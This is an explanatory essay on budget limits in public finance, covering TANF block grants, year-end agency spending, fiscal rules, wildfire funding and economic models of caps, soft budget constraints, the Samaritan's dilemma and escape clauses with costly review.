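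SNAP wasn't fully automatic either. Its open-ended design let more people enrol without a new law, but larger payments needed one. From April 2020, federal spending on SNAP averaged $9 billion a month, 71% more than in March, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *How Has the Coronavirus Pandemic Affected Federal Spending on SNAP?*. Much of that increase came from Congress letting states pay every household the maximum benefit, which raised the average benefit per person by 48% between February and May.

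### What became of the fixed grant

Congress has never adjusted TANF's basic grant for inflation, and the grant now buys about half of what federal funding for the earlier programmes bought in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* (2026). Inflation of only about 2.4% a year is enough to halve the value of a fixed sum in 29 years. In *History Shows That Block-Granting Low-Income Programs Leads to Large Funding Declines Over Time*, CBPP, a think tank critical of block grants, examined 15 such programmes created before 2000 and found that nearly all had lost value after inflation.

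The grant also did not change as people moved. In Nevada, the number of poor children has grown by half since 1997, and the funds available for each have fallen by about 65% after inflation, according to *TANF 101* (Lower-Basch and Burnside, 2026). In 2024, the grant was $358 per poor child in Texas and $4,420 in Vermont.

Much of that inequality began under AFDC. Poorer states got a higher matching rate but usually paid much lower benefits, so they drew less federal money. A charge sends resources to those willing and able to pay it, who may not be those with the greatest need. The block grant then made the early 1990s pattern of federal funding permanent.

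The contingency fund has the same weakness. A state can keep the money only if it spends more of its own than it did in 1994. Lower-Basch and Burnside point out that richer states find this easier. New York has about 6% of the US population and has received 40% of all the fund's payments.

Congress has put $608 million a year into the fund since 2017, the same in 2020 and 2021 as in the good years around them. Nearly every state counts as needy all the time, because the test compares current SNAP enrolment with mid-1990s levels. States apply for the whole year in advance, and the money is usually gone by April, so none would be left for a state whose economy collapsed in May.

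Swegle and Adams, officials at the department that runs TANF, ask whether the fund is still worth having. They note that New York received $280 million from it in 2025 while holding $2.6 billion in unspent TANF money.

### The case for the fixed grant

Defenders of the block grant can reply that its purpose was to control the cost. AFDC committed the federal government to pay more whenever a state enrolled more families. Swegle and Adams describe the 1996 change as a deliberate choice for predictable budgets, freedom for states and a stronger emphasis on work. It succeeded at least on predictability, since the basic grant has cost almost the same number of dollars every year for three decades.

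Defenders also point to open-ended programmes that grow in bad times and don't shrink afterwards. *What Do You Call an Automatic Stabilizer That Doesn't Shrink When Conditions Improve?*, from the conservative think tank AEI, notes that about 42.6 million people received food stamps (SNAP) in January 2025, roughly as many as four years earlier, although unemployment had fallen from 6.3% to about 4%. Another possible cause is that many states relaxed SNAP's limits on household assets during the recession that began in 2007, and most never fully restored them. But a fixed budget would have forced somebody to decide whether those changes were worth the cost.

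The strongest argument for block grants may be that they give states more to gain from saving money. With a 60% federal match, a state keeps only 40 cents of each dollar it saves by helping a family off cash aid. With a block grant, it keeps the whole dollar and can spend it on child care or job training. Cash and similar aid fell from 71% of spending in 1995 to less than 24% in 2024, and states moved some of the difference into child care and tax credits for working families.

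However, a state saves money when it supports fewer families, and the Congressional Research Service notes that TANF rewards states for this reduction whether or not the families find jobs. The number of families receiving aid fell from a peak of 5.1 million in 1994 to under 924,000 in December 2025. Lower-Basch and Burnside report that some states have also used the grant to pay for child welfare services that they would otherwise have had to fund themselves.

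States had built up about $8 billion in unspent grants by the end of the 2024 fiscal year, and sixteen of them held more than a full year's grant. Those states could have paid for more cash aid without a higher federal ceiling. Raising the grant in line with inflation would restore its value, but it wouldn't make cash aid cheaper for a state relative to its other uses of the money. Matching state spending on extra cash aid would make it relatively cheaper, although the poorest states would need a very high matching rate to make much use of it.

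## What fixed limits have done to spending

Economists have measured both waste and shortages under fixed limits, but a bad result can have two causes. The limit may be too low for the need, in which case a higher fixed limit would solve the problem. Or it may be too rigid, and fail even when it is right on average, because nobody can change it or carry money from one year to the next when need changes.

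### The last week of September

Most US federal agencies have some money that they must commit by 30 September or lose. Suppose one of them has $12 million for the year and expects to need about $1 million a month, though any month could bring an emergency. A careful manager puts off optional purchases in case one comes. If none does, there may be $2 million left in September, and the manager buys whatever suppliers can agree to in time. If each dollar spent this way buys 60 cents of value, and would have bought a full dollar's worth next year, the deadline has cost $800,000.

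In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) looked for a year-end rise in US federal procurement. Agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week earlier in the year. The last week therefore accounted for almost 9% of annual contract spending, compared with about 2% if agencies had spread it evenly.

A year-end surge doesn't prove waste. Congress often passes budgets months late, which delays contracts, and some work is seasonal. But Liebman and Mahoney also found that information technology projects had substantially lower quality ratings when agencies started them at the end of the year. Some of these may have been good ideas that officials put out to contract too quickly because of the deadline.

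Congress lets the Justice Department move unspent money into a fund that can pay for information technology in later years. The department's technology spending did not jump at the end of the year as other agencies' did, and the quality of its projects did not drop. This is what one would expect if the expiry date causes the waste, though it is only one department and may differ from the others in other ways.

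The problem here is that the limit is fixed, and its height matters much less. With a limit of $13 million, the manager in the example would have $3 million left in September instead of $2 million. A $10 million limit would leave nothing to waste in a quiet year, but the agency would run short in a year with an emergency.

Carrying money over has its own risks. A legislature may take a large balance as proof that the budget was too big and cut the next one, in which case managers will go back to spending everything. The balance may also grow, as it has in the states that hold more than a year's worth of unspent federal welfare grants. A cap on how much an agency can carry over, or a rule about what it can buy with the money, would limit that growth. The Justice Department's arrangement has a rule about what the money can buy.

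### Public investment when governments cut deficits

A fiscal rule is a numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt or spending. When a government has to reduce its deficit, it tends to cut investment more than day-to-day spending, because voters notice a pension cut sooner than they notice that a bridge wasn't built. Critics of fiscal rules say that rigid ones make this tendency worse.

Ardanaz, Cavallo and colleagues (2019), in *Growth friendly fiscal rules?*, tested this with data on 75 countries from 1990 to 2018. They found 299 episodes in which a government improved its budget balance two years in a row, by at least 2% of national income in total. They measured the balance before interest payments and adjusted it for booms and recessions. They counted a rule as flexible if it protected public investment, adjusted its target to the state of the economy, or had an escape clause, and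 as rigid otherwise.

| Rule in force | Episodes | Median change in public investment | Estimated effect of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 102 | −0.4% | −1.7% |
| Rigid | 79 | −4.6% | −8.9% |
| None | 118 | −3.0% | −9.1% |

The last column adjusts for economic growth, debt, population and lasting differences between countries. The estimate for flexible rules is too small to distinguish from zero. A later summary, the Inter-American Development Bank's *Can the Design of Fiscal Rules Help to Protect Productive Public Investment*, puts the fall without a flexible rule at 10%.

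These figures only partly support the usual criticism of rigid rules. Investment fell about as much in countries with no rule as in countries with a rigid one, so rigid rules did not prevent the cuts or make them deeper. They may have made cuts more frequent, since countries with rules were more likely to go through such an episode.

The difference in spending may come from how rigid the rules are or only from how tight they are. Every episode had to reach the same minimum size, so the three groups were under roughly similar pressure to cut, which is some evidence that the design of the rule matters. But the main estimate treats an adjustment of 2% of national income the same as one of 6%. If countries with flexible rules made smaller adjustments, part of the difference comes from tightness.

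The word "flexible" is also a problem because it covers three different features. When Ardanaz and colleagues tested them separately, all three seemed to help, but the estimates for escape clauses and adjusted targets were less precise. The clearest result was for rules that protect investment, and many of these leave investment out of the limit altogether. That changes what the limit covers but doesn't let anyone move it when need changes, so a funder can learn little from this result about whether an adjustable ceiling would have had the same effect. An exemption also gives officials a reason to relabel ordinary spending as investment.

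Better-run countries may be more likely both to adopt flexible rules and to maintain public investment. Ardanaz and colleagues tried to address this by using the quality of each country's institutions in 1984 to predict whether it would later have a flexible rule. The result held, but the estimate was much less precise. Good institutions in 1984 could easily have protected investment in other ways, and to use this method the researchers had to drop their control for lasting differences between countries.

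The Inter-American Development Bank notes that a government may be right to cut investment if its projects are inefficient, if it has recently built too much, or if poor households need cash more urgently.

The European Union changed its limits on members' deficits in April 2024. Bruegel's *How do new EU fiscal rules protect public investment* (2025) explains that the new rules don't exempt investment, but they let a government take seven years rather than four to reduce its deficit if it keeps investment up and meets other conditions.

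### Deficit cuts when lenders are nervous

The timing of cuts can matter as much as what a government cuts. *The Cost of Credibility* (Andrian, Rodriguez and Valencia, 2026) examines how much deficit reduction raises the risk of a recession, using data from about 100 countries from 1990 to 2022. It compares times when a government could borrow at nearly the same interest rate as a benchmark borrower such as the US Treasury with times when lenders demanded a higher premium.

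When the premium was high, each deficit cut of 1 percent of national income raised the estimated probability of a recession by 7.9 percentage points under stringent rules and 2.0 points under weak ones. When the premium was low, cutting the deficit made little difference to the risk under either.

The increase in a high-premium period also depended on the kind of limit. It was 9.3 points under stringent limits on the budget balance, 7.4 under limits on debt, and 4.5 under limits on spending, though the last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is probably because a recession reduces tax revenue. A government with a fixed deficit limit then has to cut spending or raise taxes, while one with a fixed spending limit can keep spending the same amount. A balance limit can therefore become tight in a bad year without anyone changing it, so rigidity and tightness are hard to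 separate here.

They are even harder to separate in the data. Andrian and colleagues measured stringency with an index of the quality of each country's rules. The index gives credit for legal force, enforcement and independent monitoring, but also for having an escape clause, so a high score doesn't mean that a rule is rigid. They argue that most of the rules were rigid in practice, because only 8% of the episodes before 2008 and 48% of those after took place under a rule with an escape clause. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not compare similar rules with and without a clause.

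The premium that the study calls "high" is only about 0.4 percentage points, far below what governments pay in a debt crisis. The study, which is still a draft, supports the claim that strictly enforced limits can make deficit cuts more costly in bad times. It gives weaker support to the claim that adjustable limits would have avoided that cost.

### How fighting fires used up the money for preventing them

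Some needs can't wait for a budget. If a wildfire is approaching a town, the US Forest Service will fight it even if its firefighting account is empty. A ceiling on that account therefore does little to limit firefighting, and other work loses money instead.

Until 2018, the Forest Service and the Interior Department each paid for firefighting mainly from an ordinary account and a separate reserve. If both ran out, the law let them take money from their other accounts, a practice known as fire borrowing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Wildfire Suppression Spending*. Those other accounts paid for work such as clearing brush and thinning forests, which makes later fires less severe. Congress could replace the money afterwards, but that was too late for a crew that had already missed the season for thinning.

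The agencies had based their requests for firefighting money on average costs over the previous ten years. As fires became more expensive, that average lagged behind the actual cost. The average also rose every year, and because the requests had to fit under the same overall spending limits as everything else, they left less for other programmes even in years without borrowing. The reserves, which Congress funded from 2010 to 2018, also had to fit under those limits.

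In March 2018, Congress agreed to exempt a set amount of firefighting money from the spending limits, starting in fiscal year 2020. The amount began at $2.25 billion and reaches $2.95 billion in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Wildfire and the Budget in the 119th Congress*. To use it, Congress must first provide $1.011 billion for the Forest Service's ordinary firefighting account and $383.7 million for Interior's. Without that condition, Congress could cut the ordinary accounts, spend the savings elsewhere and pay for every fire with the exempt money.

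Congress provided the full $2.85 billion that the law allowed for fiscal year 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Passes FY2026 Wildfire Funding Bill*. The two ordinary accounts brought the total for fighting fires to about $4.2 billion.

The repair was less flexible than it looks, because the exempt amount goes up by $100 million every year whether the last fire season was mild or terrible. Congress in effect added a second fixed ceiling on top of the first, which suggests that much of the original trouble was that the first ceiling was too low. The new money does have some flexibility because it doesn't expire at the end of the year. A fixed yearly sum can cope with uneven fire seasons much better if money left over from quiet years can help pay for bad ones. Interior's reserve fund has carried forward $405 million from its 2024 and 2025 money, according to OpenOMB's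 *Wildfire Suppression Operations Reserve Fund and 1 other account*.

The arrangement ends on 30 September 2027, the last day of fiscal year 2027. In January, Heller (2026) reported in *Forest Service nears a return to ‘fire borrowing’ unless Congress acts* that lawmakers had not agreed on how or when to extend it. If it lapses, firefighting spending above the two ordinary accounts will again have to compete with other programmes for funds, unless Congress treats it as emergency spending.

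The Trump administration has also proposed merging the two agencies' fire operations. Congress kept their budgets separate for 2026 and ordered a study of the idea, according to the Council of Western State Foresters. A merger might make it easier to move money between the agencies during a bad season, but it wouldn't increase the total.

### Whether limits hold deficits down

The damage has to be weighed against what limits are for. Potrafke (2023), in *The economic consequences of fiscal rules*, reviewed the research and concluded that fiscal rules reduce deficits, public spending and borrowing costs. In several of the studies, governments with lax rules paid over 1.5 percentage points more in interest than governments with stringent ones. He found no sign that rules reduce public investment, which fits the similar falls under rigid rules and no rules in the table above. (The Initiative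 New Social Market Economy, a German advocacy group that favours free markets, helped to fund the review.)

One result he cites is that national income is about 15% higher in the long run in countries with fiscal rules in their constitutions. An effect that large is hard to take at face value, because it probably also reflects other differences between those countries and the rest.

The same difficulty affects most of this research, because governments usually choose their own rules. Voters who dislike debt tend to elect careful politicians and also to support a legal limit on deficits. Their country would have had small deficits anyway, but in a simple comparison the rule appears to be the cause. The timing of a rule can also distort the comparison. A government may adopt a rule after a debt scare, when it was going to cut the deficit in any case, or in a boom, when the rule is easy to obey.

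*Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combines the results of 30 studies, which together showed that rules restrain budgets. But the effect was weaker in studies that accounted for governments choosing their own rules, and there were signs that studies finding an effect were more likely to be published. After adjustment for both biases, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A long list of studies finding restraint is therefore weaker evidence than it appears to be, though this result doesn't show that rules are useless.

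It is also unclear whether a limit has to be strict to work. López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou (2024), in *Do Binding Fiscal Rules Enhance Fiscal Stability?*, studied the 27 EU countries from 1995 to 2022. Countries that kept their deficits within 3% of national income had better budget balances, but keeping to the EU's other limits as well brought no further gain. Strong legal backing and outside monitoring were not necessary either. The first result is partly true by definition, because a country complies by having a small deficit. To reduce that problem, they predicted each country's compliance from that of similar neighbouring countries. This helps only if the neighbours' budgets don't affect the country's own budget in other ways.

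Governments can also obey a limit by spending outside it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany wanted to spend more on defence than its constitutional debt limit allowed, so it set up a special fund that the limit did not cover. Potrafke notes that nobody has yet compiled national data on budgets of this kind. Some of the restraint that researchers find in official deficits may therefore reflect spending that governments moved outside the limit.

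The best evidence that limits work comes from places that did not choose them. In 1999, Italy's central government imposed fiscal rules on all municipalities, and in 2001 it relaxed them for those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Grembi and colleagues, whose study Potrafke singles out, compared towns just below that line with towns just above it, before and after the change. These towns are much alike, and comparing them over time accounts for any lasting differences. Over the next four years, deficits rose by around 30% in the towns where the rules were relaxed.

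Those towns also had lower taxes, so a looser limit on deficits didn't simply mean more spending. Because the government relaxed the rules outright, the comparison is between a tighter limit and a looser one. We can't infer from it what the towns would have done if the limit had stayed in place and they could have asked for more.

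## Why a limit that can be raised invites overspending

Suppose Italy's central government had kept its deficit limits for small towns but let any town ask for a higher limit. Some towns would have asked because a bridge had failed, and others because the mayor wanted to spend more before an election. All would have called the need urgent, and the government would have had trouble telling the two kinds of request apart.

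A town like this has private information, which is a reason to give it discretion, but it may also be biased toward spending, which is a reason to restrict it. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out the best compromise. The paper is mainly about people who save too little, but it also applies the result to governments that value public spending more than their citizens do.

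### A spender who knows more and wants more

Suppose a funder gives a relief agency €100 million to cover this year and next. The agency then learns how great this year's need is, but the funder never does. Call this need θ, with an average of 1. If the agency spends c this year and leaves k for next year, the funder values the result at

θU(c) + W(k)

and the agency values it at

θU(c) + βW(k)

U and W are the benefits of spending in each year, and each further euro does less good than the one before. The spending bias is measured by β, which is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.8, the agency gives next year's benefits only 80% of the weight that the funder gives them. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, suggest one source of such a bias. A politician may care less about next year's money because someone else may be spending it. In that case, β is the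 politician's chance of still being in government.

The funder can't charge or fine the agency. It can only decide which amounts the agency may choose from.

Suppose U and W are logarithms, so that each 1% increase in spending adds the same benefit. The funder would like the agency to spend a share θ/(θ + 1) of the money this year, but the agency prefers θ/(θ + β). With β = 0.8 and need anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the shares are:

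| Need (θ) | Funder's ideal | Agency's choice with no cap | Agency's choice under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| 0.75 | 42.9% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 1.25 | 55.6% | 61.0% | 55.6% |
| 1.5 | 60.0% | 65.2% | 55.6% |

With no cap, the agency overspends by 5 or 6 percentage points whatever the need. But its spending still rises with need, which wouldn't happen if the funder fixed the amount in advance.

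### Where to put the cap

Let t be the lowest need at which the agency reaches the cap. Raising the cap by a euro changes spending only when need is above t, in which case the agency spends the extra euro this year instead of next. In those cases, the funder gains E[θ | θ ≥ t] × U′(c) on average and loses W′(k), where E[θ | θ ≥ t] is the average need, and U′ and W′ are the benefits of one more euro this year and next. At the best cap, the gain equals the loss.

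An agency with need of exactly t would choose the capped amount anyway, so for that agency t × U′(c) = β × W′(k). Combining the two equations gives

E[θ | θ ≥ t] = t/β

The best cap is therefore the amount the funder would choose if it knew only that need was at least t.

If every need from 0.5 to 1.5 is equally likely, the average need above t is (t + 1.5)/2, and the equation gives t = 1.5β/(2 − β).

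| β | t | Cases in which the cap binds | Cap, as a share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 27% | 57.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 50% | 55.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 69% | 53.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% | 50.0% |

A more biased agency gets a lower cap and reaches it more often. At β = 0.5 the cap binds in every case, so the agency has no discretion and the funder could fix the amount instead. The best cap changes by only about 2 points for each 0.1 change in β, so a funder with a rough idea of the bias can still set a cap close to it.

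When β is 0.8, the neediest agency, with need of 1.5, should ideally spend 60% of the money this year, but the cap stops it at 55.6%. The funder knowingly sets the cap below 60% because every agency with need above 1.2 would spend up to a 60% cap, though only an agency with need of 1.5 should spend that much. The funder could fully cover the greatest need without allowing overspending only if the agency had no spending bias.

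If the funder kept the cap at 55.6% but allowed 60% when the agency reported extreme need, it would lose on average by granting the higher amount. The agency would ask for 60% whenever its need was above about 1.10, which is 40% of the time, but the funder would want to grant it only when need was above about 1.37, or 13% of the time. The funder would therefore rather refuse about two requests in three. It can't tell which ones, because the agency will report a need of 1.5 every time it asks.

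A cap with discretion below it does much better than either a fixed amount or full discretion. If we set the funder's expected loss with no cap at 100, the loss is about 180 when the funder fixes spending at 50% and 59 under the best cap. When the bias is strong, however, a fixed amount does better than full discretion. At β = 0.5, its expected loss is only about a fifth as large.

### When a simple cap is the best rule

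The funder could use a more complicated rule than a cap, such as forbidding spending between 45% and 50% while allowing amounts on either side. An agency that wanted 47% would have to move down to 45% or up to 50%. The funder gains when agencies move down and loses when they move up, so this rule helps only if many more agencies move down than up.

Amador and colleagues turned this into an exact condition. F(θ) is again the probability that need is no greater than θ, and f(θ) is the density, meaning how likely needs close to θ are. A simple cap is the best rule if

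F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

rises with θ all the way up to t. If it doesn't, no simple cap is best. It always rises for a uniform distribution, because F rises and f stays constant. With β = 0.8, the condition fails only where a 1% increase in need lowers the density by more than 6%, which is a steep fall. The milder the bias, the steeper the fall has to be.

Where the condition fails, the best rule may include what economists call money burning, which lets the agency spend more this year only if it gives up some of the money altogether. This is wasteful, but the loss may deter an agency with a modest need from spending more.

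The best rule includes an upper limit whether or not the condition holds, provided that need has some maximum. In the example, an agency with need of 1.1 wants the amount that the funder would choose at a need of 1.375, which is a possible level of need. An agency with need above 1.2 wants more than 60%, which the funder wouldn't choose at any possible need, so letting such agencies choose their own amounts would only vary how much they overspend.

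If need has no maximum, the best rule can be completely different. For need that follows the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, Amador and colleagues found that the funder should allow no discretion if the tail exponent is at least 1/(1 − β), and full discretion if it is lower. With β = 0.8, the dividing line is 5. The heavy-tailed need that made every fixed limit perform badly earlier had an exponent of 1.5. A funder facing that kind of need should let the agency divide its fixed total as it likes, unless β is below a third. Full discretion is best in such cases because, however high the cap, the average need among those who reach it is far enough above it to justify raising it. Few real needs are unlimited, but a tight cap on catastrophe spending depends on an assumption about how bad catastrophes can get.

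A real agency also divides its spending among several purposes, such as food and shelter. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World*, studied a spender who privately knows how much each purpose needs and how urgent current spending is. A single limit on the total may not be enough, even though the funder and the agency agree on how to divide whatever the agency spends this year. If the bias is weak, the funder sets the overall limit high, and an agency with an unusually great need for shelter alone can overspend without reaching it. A separate cap on shelter then helps, even though it sometimes forces the agency to buy the wrong mixture. If the bias is strong, the overall limit is tight enough to curb overspending by itself, and separate caps only distort the mixture. A budget with many small ceilings is therefore poor evidence that the funder distrusts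 the spender, at least among the caps and floors that Galperti considered.

### When this year's need predicts next year's

If need in one year doesn't help the funder predict need in the next, the best rule doesn't depend on the agency's past requests. But a country in a recession this year is more likely than usual to be in one next year. Halac and Yared found that when need persists like this, the best rule does depend on past requests, because the funder can discourage exaggeration now by promising limits that are too loose later.

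In the paper's numerical example, need is either 2 or 3, β is 0.6, and benefits one year later count for 90% as much. Suppose need has a 75% chance of staying the same from one year to the next, and the agency has two more years after this one. The best limit for next year would let the agency spend 53.8% of the remaining money if its need this year was truly high, but 51.3% would be better if its need was low and it lied.

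Suppose the funder sets next year's limit at 56% for any agency that reports high need. An agency will spend up to that limit next year whatever its need, leaving too little for the last year. An honest agency loses only a little, because 56% is close to what it should spend, but an agency that lied loses nearly three times as much. Agencies care somewhat about the later years when they report their need, so expecting a lax limit makes lying less attractive. If need were unrelated from year to year, both agencies would lose equally and the lax limit would not discourage lying.

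Each report of low need returns the agency to the strict rules. During a run of high reports, the limits alternate between looser and tighter, because a loose limit one year makes it easier for the agency to be honest that year, so the limit the year after can be stricter. Halac and Yared show that a government could put this into practice with two debt limits, a low one for normal times and a higher one that it can use by invoking an escape clause. Both limits would depend on current debt, last year's need and how long ago times were last normal.

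This seems hard to apply in practice. When the lax year arrives, the funder would do better to impose the strict limit, and an agency that expects this will not take the threat of a lax year seriously. If governments can renegotiate the rule every year, the best they can do is an ordinary debt limit based on current debt and last year's need. The long-run effects can also be severe, because repeated years of high need can push a government to the most debt it can carry. Funders can probably still use the narrower lesson that they should treat a request differently if the same agency made one last year.

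### When the funder would rather pay

A cap works in this theory because the funder keeps to it. But if everyone could see that an agency had reached the cap and people were still going hungry, the funder might well prefer to pay more, and spenders can foresee that. When spenders expect the funder to raise a limit once they reach it, they face what the Hungarian economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint. He developed the idea to explain why loss-making socialist firms, which expected the state to cover their losses, did so little to cut costs. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (2014) dates his first statement of the idea to 1976 and objects to confining it to those firms.

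*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a lender who cares only about profit can have the same problem, even without political pressure or weak will.

Suppose a poor project costs 1 now and 1 later and returns 1.5. It loses 0.5 overall, so nobody should start it. But once the lender has spent the first 1, it can't get that money back by stopping, and spending another 1 brings in 1.5. Finishing the project therefore leaves the lender 0.5 better off than stopping, so it will pay the second instalment even if it sincerely announced a firm limit of 1.

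The lender funds poor projects in the first place because it can't yet tell them from good ones. Suppose three applicants in four have a good project, which costs 1 and returns 1.4. If everyone applies, the lender earns 0.4 on each good project and loses 0.5 on each poor one, for an average gain of 0.175 per applicant. Because the average is positive, the lender funds every applicant.

Managers of poor projects apply because they expect the lender to raise the limit. Suppose a manager gains 0.2 in salary and reputation if the project is completed, but loses 0.1 if the lender stops it halfway. If managers believed the lender would enforce the limit, those with poor projects would not apply, and the lender's average gain would rise to 0.4 per applicant.

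Better information at the review wouldn't help, because the lender already knows how bad the project is by the time of the second payment, and paying is still the right decision. The lender loses money because it can't commit in advance to refusing that payment, unlike the funder in the relief example, which lost money because it couldn't see the need. A funder who cares about the manager's welfare as well as its own money has an even softer limit, because it will finish projects that a profit-seeking lender would abandon. Dewatripont and Maskin make this point about central planners.

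### Why two lenders can be firmer than one

Dewatripont and Maskin proposed dividing the money between two lenders, so that the one who starts a project can't finish it alone. They assumed that a lender can improve a poor project by supervising it closely, and that an outsider can't see how closely the lender supervised it.

The return of 1.5 could come from a project that, once finished, pays 4 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Supervising the project closely enough for it to succeed with probability p costs the lender 2.67p². A lender who will keep the whole payment chooses p = 0.75, which brings in 3 on average and costs 1.5, leaving a return of 1.5.

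Suppose the second payment has to come from another lender. If that lender expects a 75% chance of success, it needs 1.33 out of the 4 to get its money back on average. The first lender then keeps only 2.67, so close supervision is worth less to it, and it chooses p = 0.5. The second lender anticipates this, and at p = 0.5 it needs 2. That leaves the first lender with 2, so it lowers p to 0.375, and the second lender then needs 2.67. They never reach terms that both can accept. The manager foresees that the project will get no second payment, and so never applies.

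The division works by making the rescue less profitable. The poor project never starts, so the first lender saves 0.5 and the manager loses only the 0.2 they would have gained from finishing it. The division wouldn't work if finishing the project were worthwhile even with poor supervision. Involving more parties may also make any rescue harder to arrange.

This discipline hurts good projects that are slow. Suppose a capable manager could run a project that costs 1 now and 1 later and returns 2.6. It is better than the quick project, but lenders who can't easily make a second payment will tend to turn it away. Capable managers then choose quick projects, which makes it more profitable for lenders to stay small. Dewatripont and Maskin found that an economy can settle into this pattern or into one with large lenders and long projects, and that the second can be better for everyone even though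 large lenders also finance some poor projects. A funder whose best projects take years should therefore be wary of imposing discipline this way.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

Similar reasoning applies to charity and disaster relief, where people can die if a funder refuses to pay. The economist James Buchanan described the problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. The Samaritan would rather help than watch someone suffer, and the other person, knowing this, takes less care to avoid needing help.

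Suppose a town can build a flood wall for €2 million. Without the wall, it has a 10% chance of a flood that does €50 million of damage, an expected loss of €5 million, so the wall is worth building. But if the town expects the government to pay 80% of the damage, its own expected loss is only €1 million, and it saves money on average by not building. The government's expected bill is then €4 million. It could avoid that bill by promising never to help, but it would break the promise once a flood had left families homeless.

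The same argument applies to foreign aid. According to Philanthropy Daily, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and three co-authors reproduced Buchanan's example in a 2001 study of aid. Donors attach conditions to aid partly because generous help may lead recipients to make less effort of their own.

Buchanan's main answer was strategic courage, the willingness to accept harm now for the sake of better behaviour later. Dughera and Marciano, in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, built altruism into his model and found that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to hold firm. They also found that altruism alone doesn't produce the dilemma. The Samaritan must also dislike helping someone who makes no effort in return, because a Samaritan who didn't mind would spend a lot without facing a dilemma.

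### Holding firm, and when not to

Refusing to raise a limit is easier for a funder that will face the same choice many times, because a refusal builds a reputation. The lender in the earlier example loses 0.5 by abandoning a half-finished project and saves 0.5 for each poor project that the refusal deters, so refusing is worthwhile if it deters more than one such project. That is plausible for a development bank with hundreds of applicants a year, but much less so for a fund that will close next year or a government facing a once-in-a-century flood. Future applicants also have to hear about the refusal and believe that it would apply to them.

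The funder can instead hand the decision to someone who will find it easier to refuse. Dughera and Marciano (2025) explain in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* that Buchanan recommended institutions that keep the giver from being personally involved. An agency with fixed rules and no money of its own to add can refuse a plea that a minister could not. But this works only if nobody above the agency is willing to pay. When the US contingency fund for welfare ran low in the recession that began in 2007, Congress created another fund. A state that remembers this has less reason to save for the next recession, however strict the agency's rules are.

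In the flood example, the government could also build the wall itself for €2 million, half of what it expects to spend on relief. This would take no courage, because the government already knows that it will pay for the disaster.

Some rescues are right even when everyone expects them. If the wall cost €8 million, the town would be correct not to build it, because it could expect to save only €5 million. Refusing help after a flood would then add to the suffering, and could only push towns into building walls that aren't worth the money. Refusal also can't improve the behaviour of people who had no say, such as the children of a town whose council neglected its defences. It may make the next council more careful, but these children would suffer for it.

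A good project can also need more money because of bad luck. Suppose a storm destroys one when it is half built, and it now needs a second payment of 1 to return its 1.4. The funder should pay, just as it would for the poor project, but here the payment doesn't encourage anyone to start a worthless project. A funder known to refuse would drive away good applicants who fear a storm. But managers of poor projects will also claim bad luck, so the funder needs some way to check their claims or penalize false ones.

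## Escape clauses and the cost of checking claims of need

A funder can often find out whether a claim of need is true by sending an engineer to look at the half-built project or an auditor to read the agency's accounts. Since checks take money and time, the funder has to choose which claims to check. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, added checks to the model in which a plain cap was usually the best rule, so that the funder can pay for a review that reveals the agency's true need.

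The main rule is a cap with an escape clause. The agency can spend any amount up to the cap without explaining itself. If it needs much more, it can ask for a review, and if the review confirms the need, it gets the amount the funder would choose. If the review finds that the need is too low, the funder penalises the agency for asking.

### Reviews make a lower cap possible

The relief agency in the earlier example has €100 million for two years, a spending bias of β = 0.8, and need anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. Without reviews, the best cap was 55.6% of the money, which was too low for the neediest agencies.

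Suppose the funder reviews every agency with need above some level r. The remaining agencies are like a population whose greatest need is r, so the earlier equation for the cap still works with r in place of 1.5. It gives t = βr/(2 − β), and the cap is the funder's ideal amount at a need of t/β. The funder should lower r until the cap's harm to an agency with need r equals the cost of a review.

If r is 1.2, then t is 0.8 and the cap is 50%, the ideal amount at a need of 1. This is the best choice when a review costs about €455,000. The table gives the best version of the rule at other costs. The cost of a review is measured by the good the money would do at average need, and losses are scaled so that the expected loss with no cap is 100.

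| Cost of a review | Cap without a review | Need that qualifies | Cases reviewed | Expected loss, including reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over €504,000 | 55.6% | None | 0% | 59 |
| €455,000 | 50.0% | Above 1.2 | 30% | 58 |
| €415,000 | 45.5% | Above 1.0 | 50% | 55 |
| €353,000 | 38.5% | Above 0.75 | 75% | 49 |

If a review costs more than €504,000, that exceeds the harm the plain cap does to even the neediest agency, so the funder should keep the plain cap. As reviews get cheaper, the cap for agencies that aren't reviewed falls. The plain cap had to leave some room for agencies in serious need. Once those agencies can get money through a review, the funder can lower the cap for the rest, which reduces how much an agency with modest need can overspend. A funder that adds an escape clause but keeps its old cap misses part of the benefit.

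The funder should never review every agency, however cheap reviews are. It can let the least needy agencies take a small fixed amount without review, because the harm from getting that amount slightly wrong is less than the cost of checking.

### Checking only the middling claims

Halac and Yared proved that a cap with an escape clause is the best possible rule if reviews are cheap enough, though the costs in the table may not be that low. When reviews cost more, the funder can sometimes do better by reviewing mid-sized requests and approving the largest ones without review.

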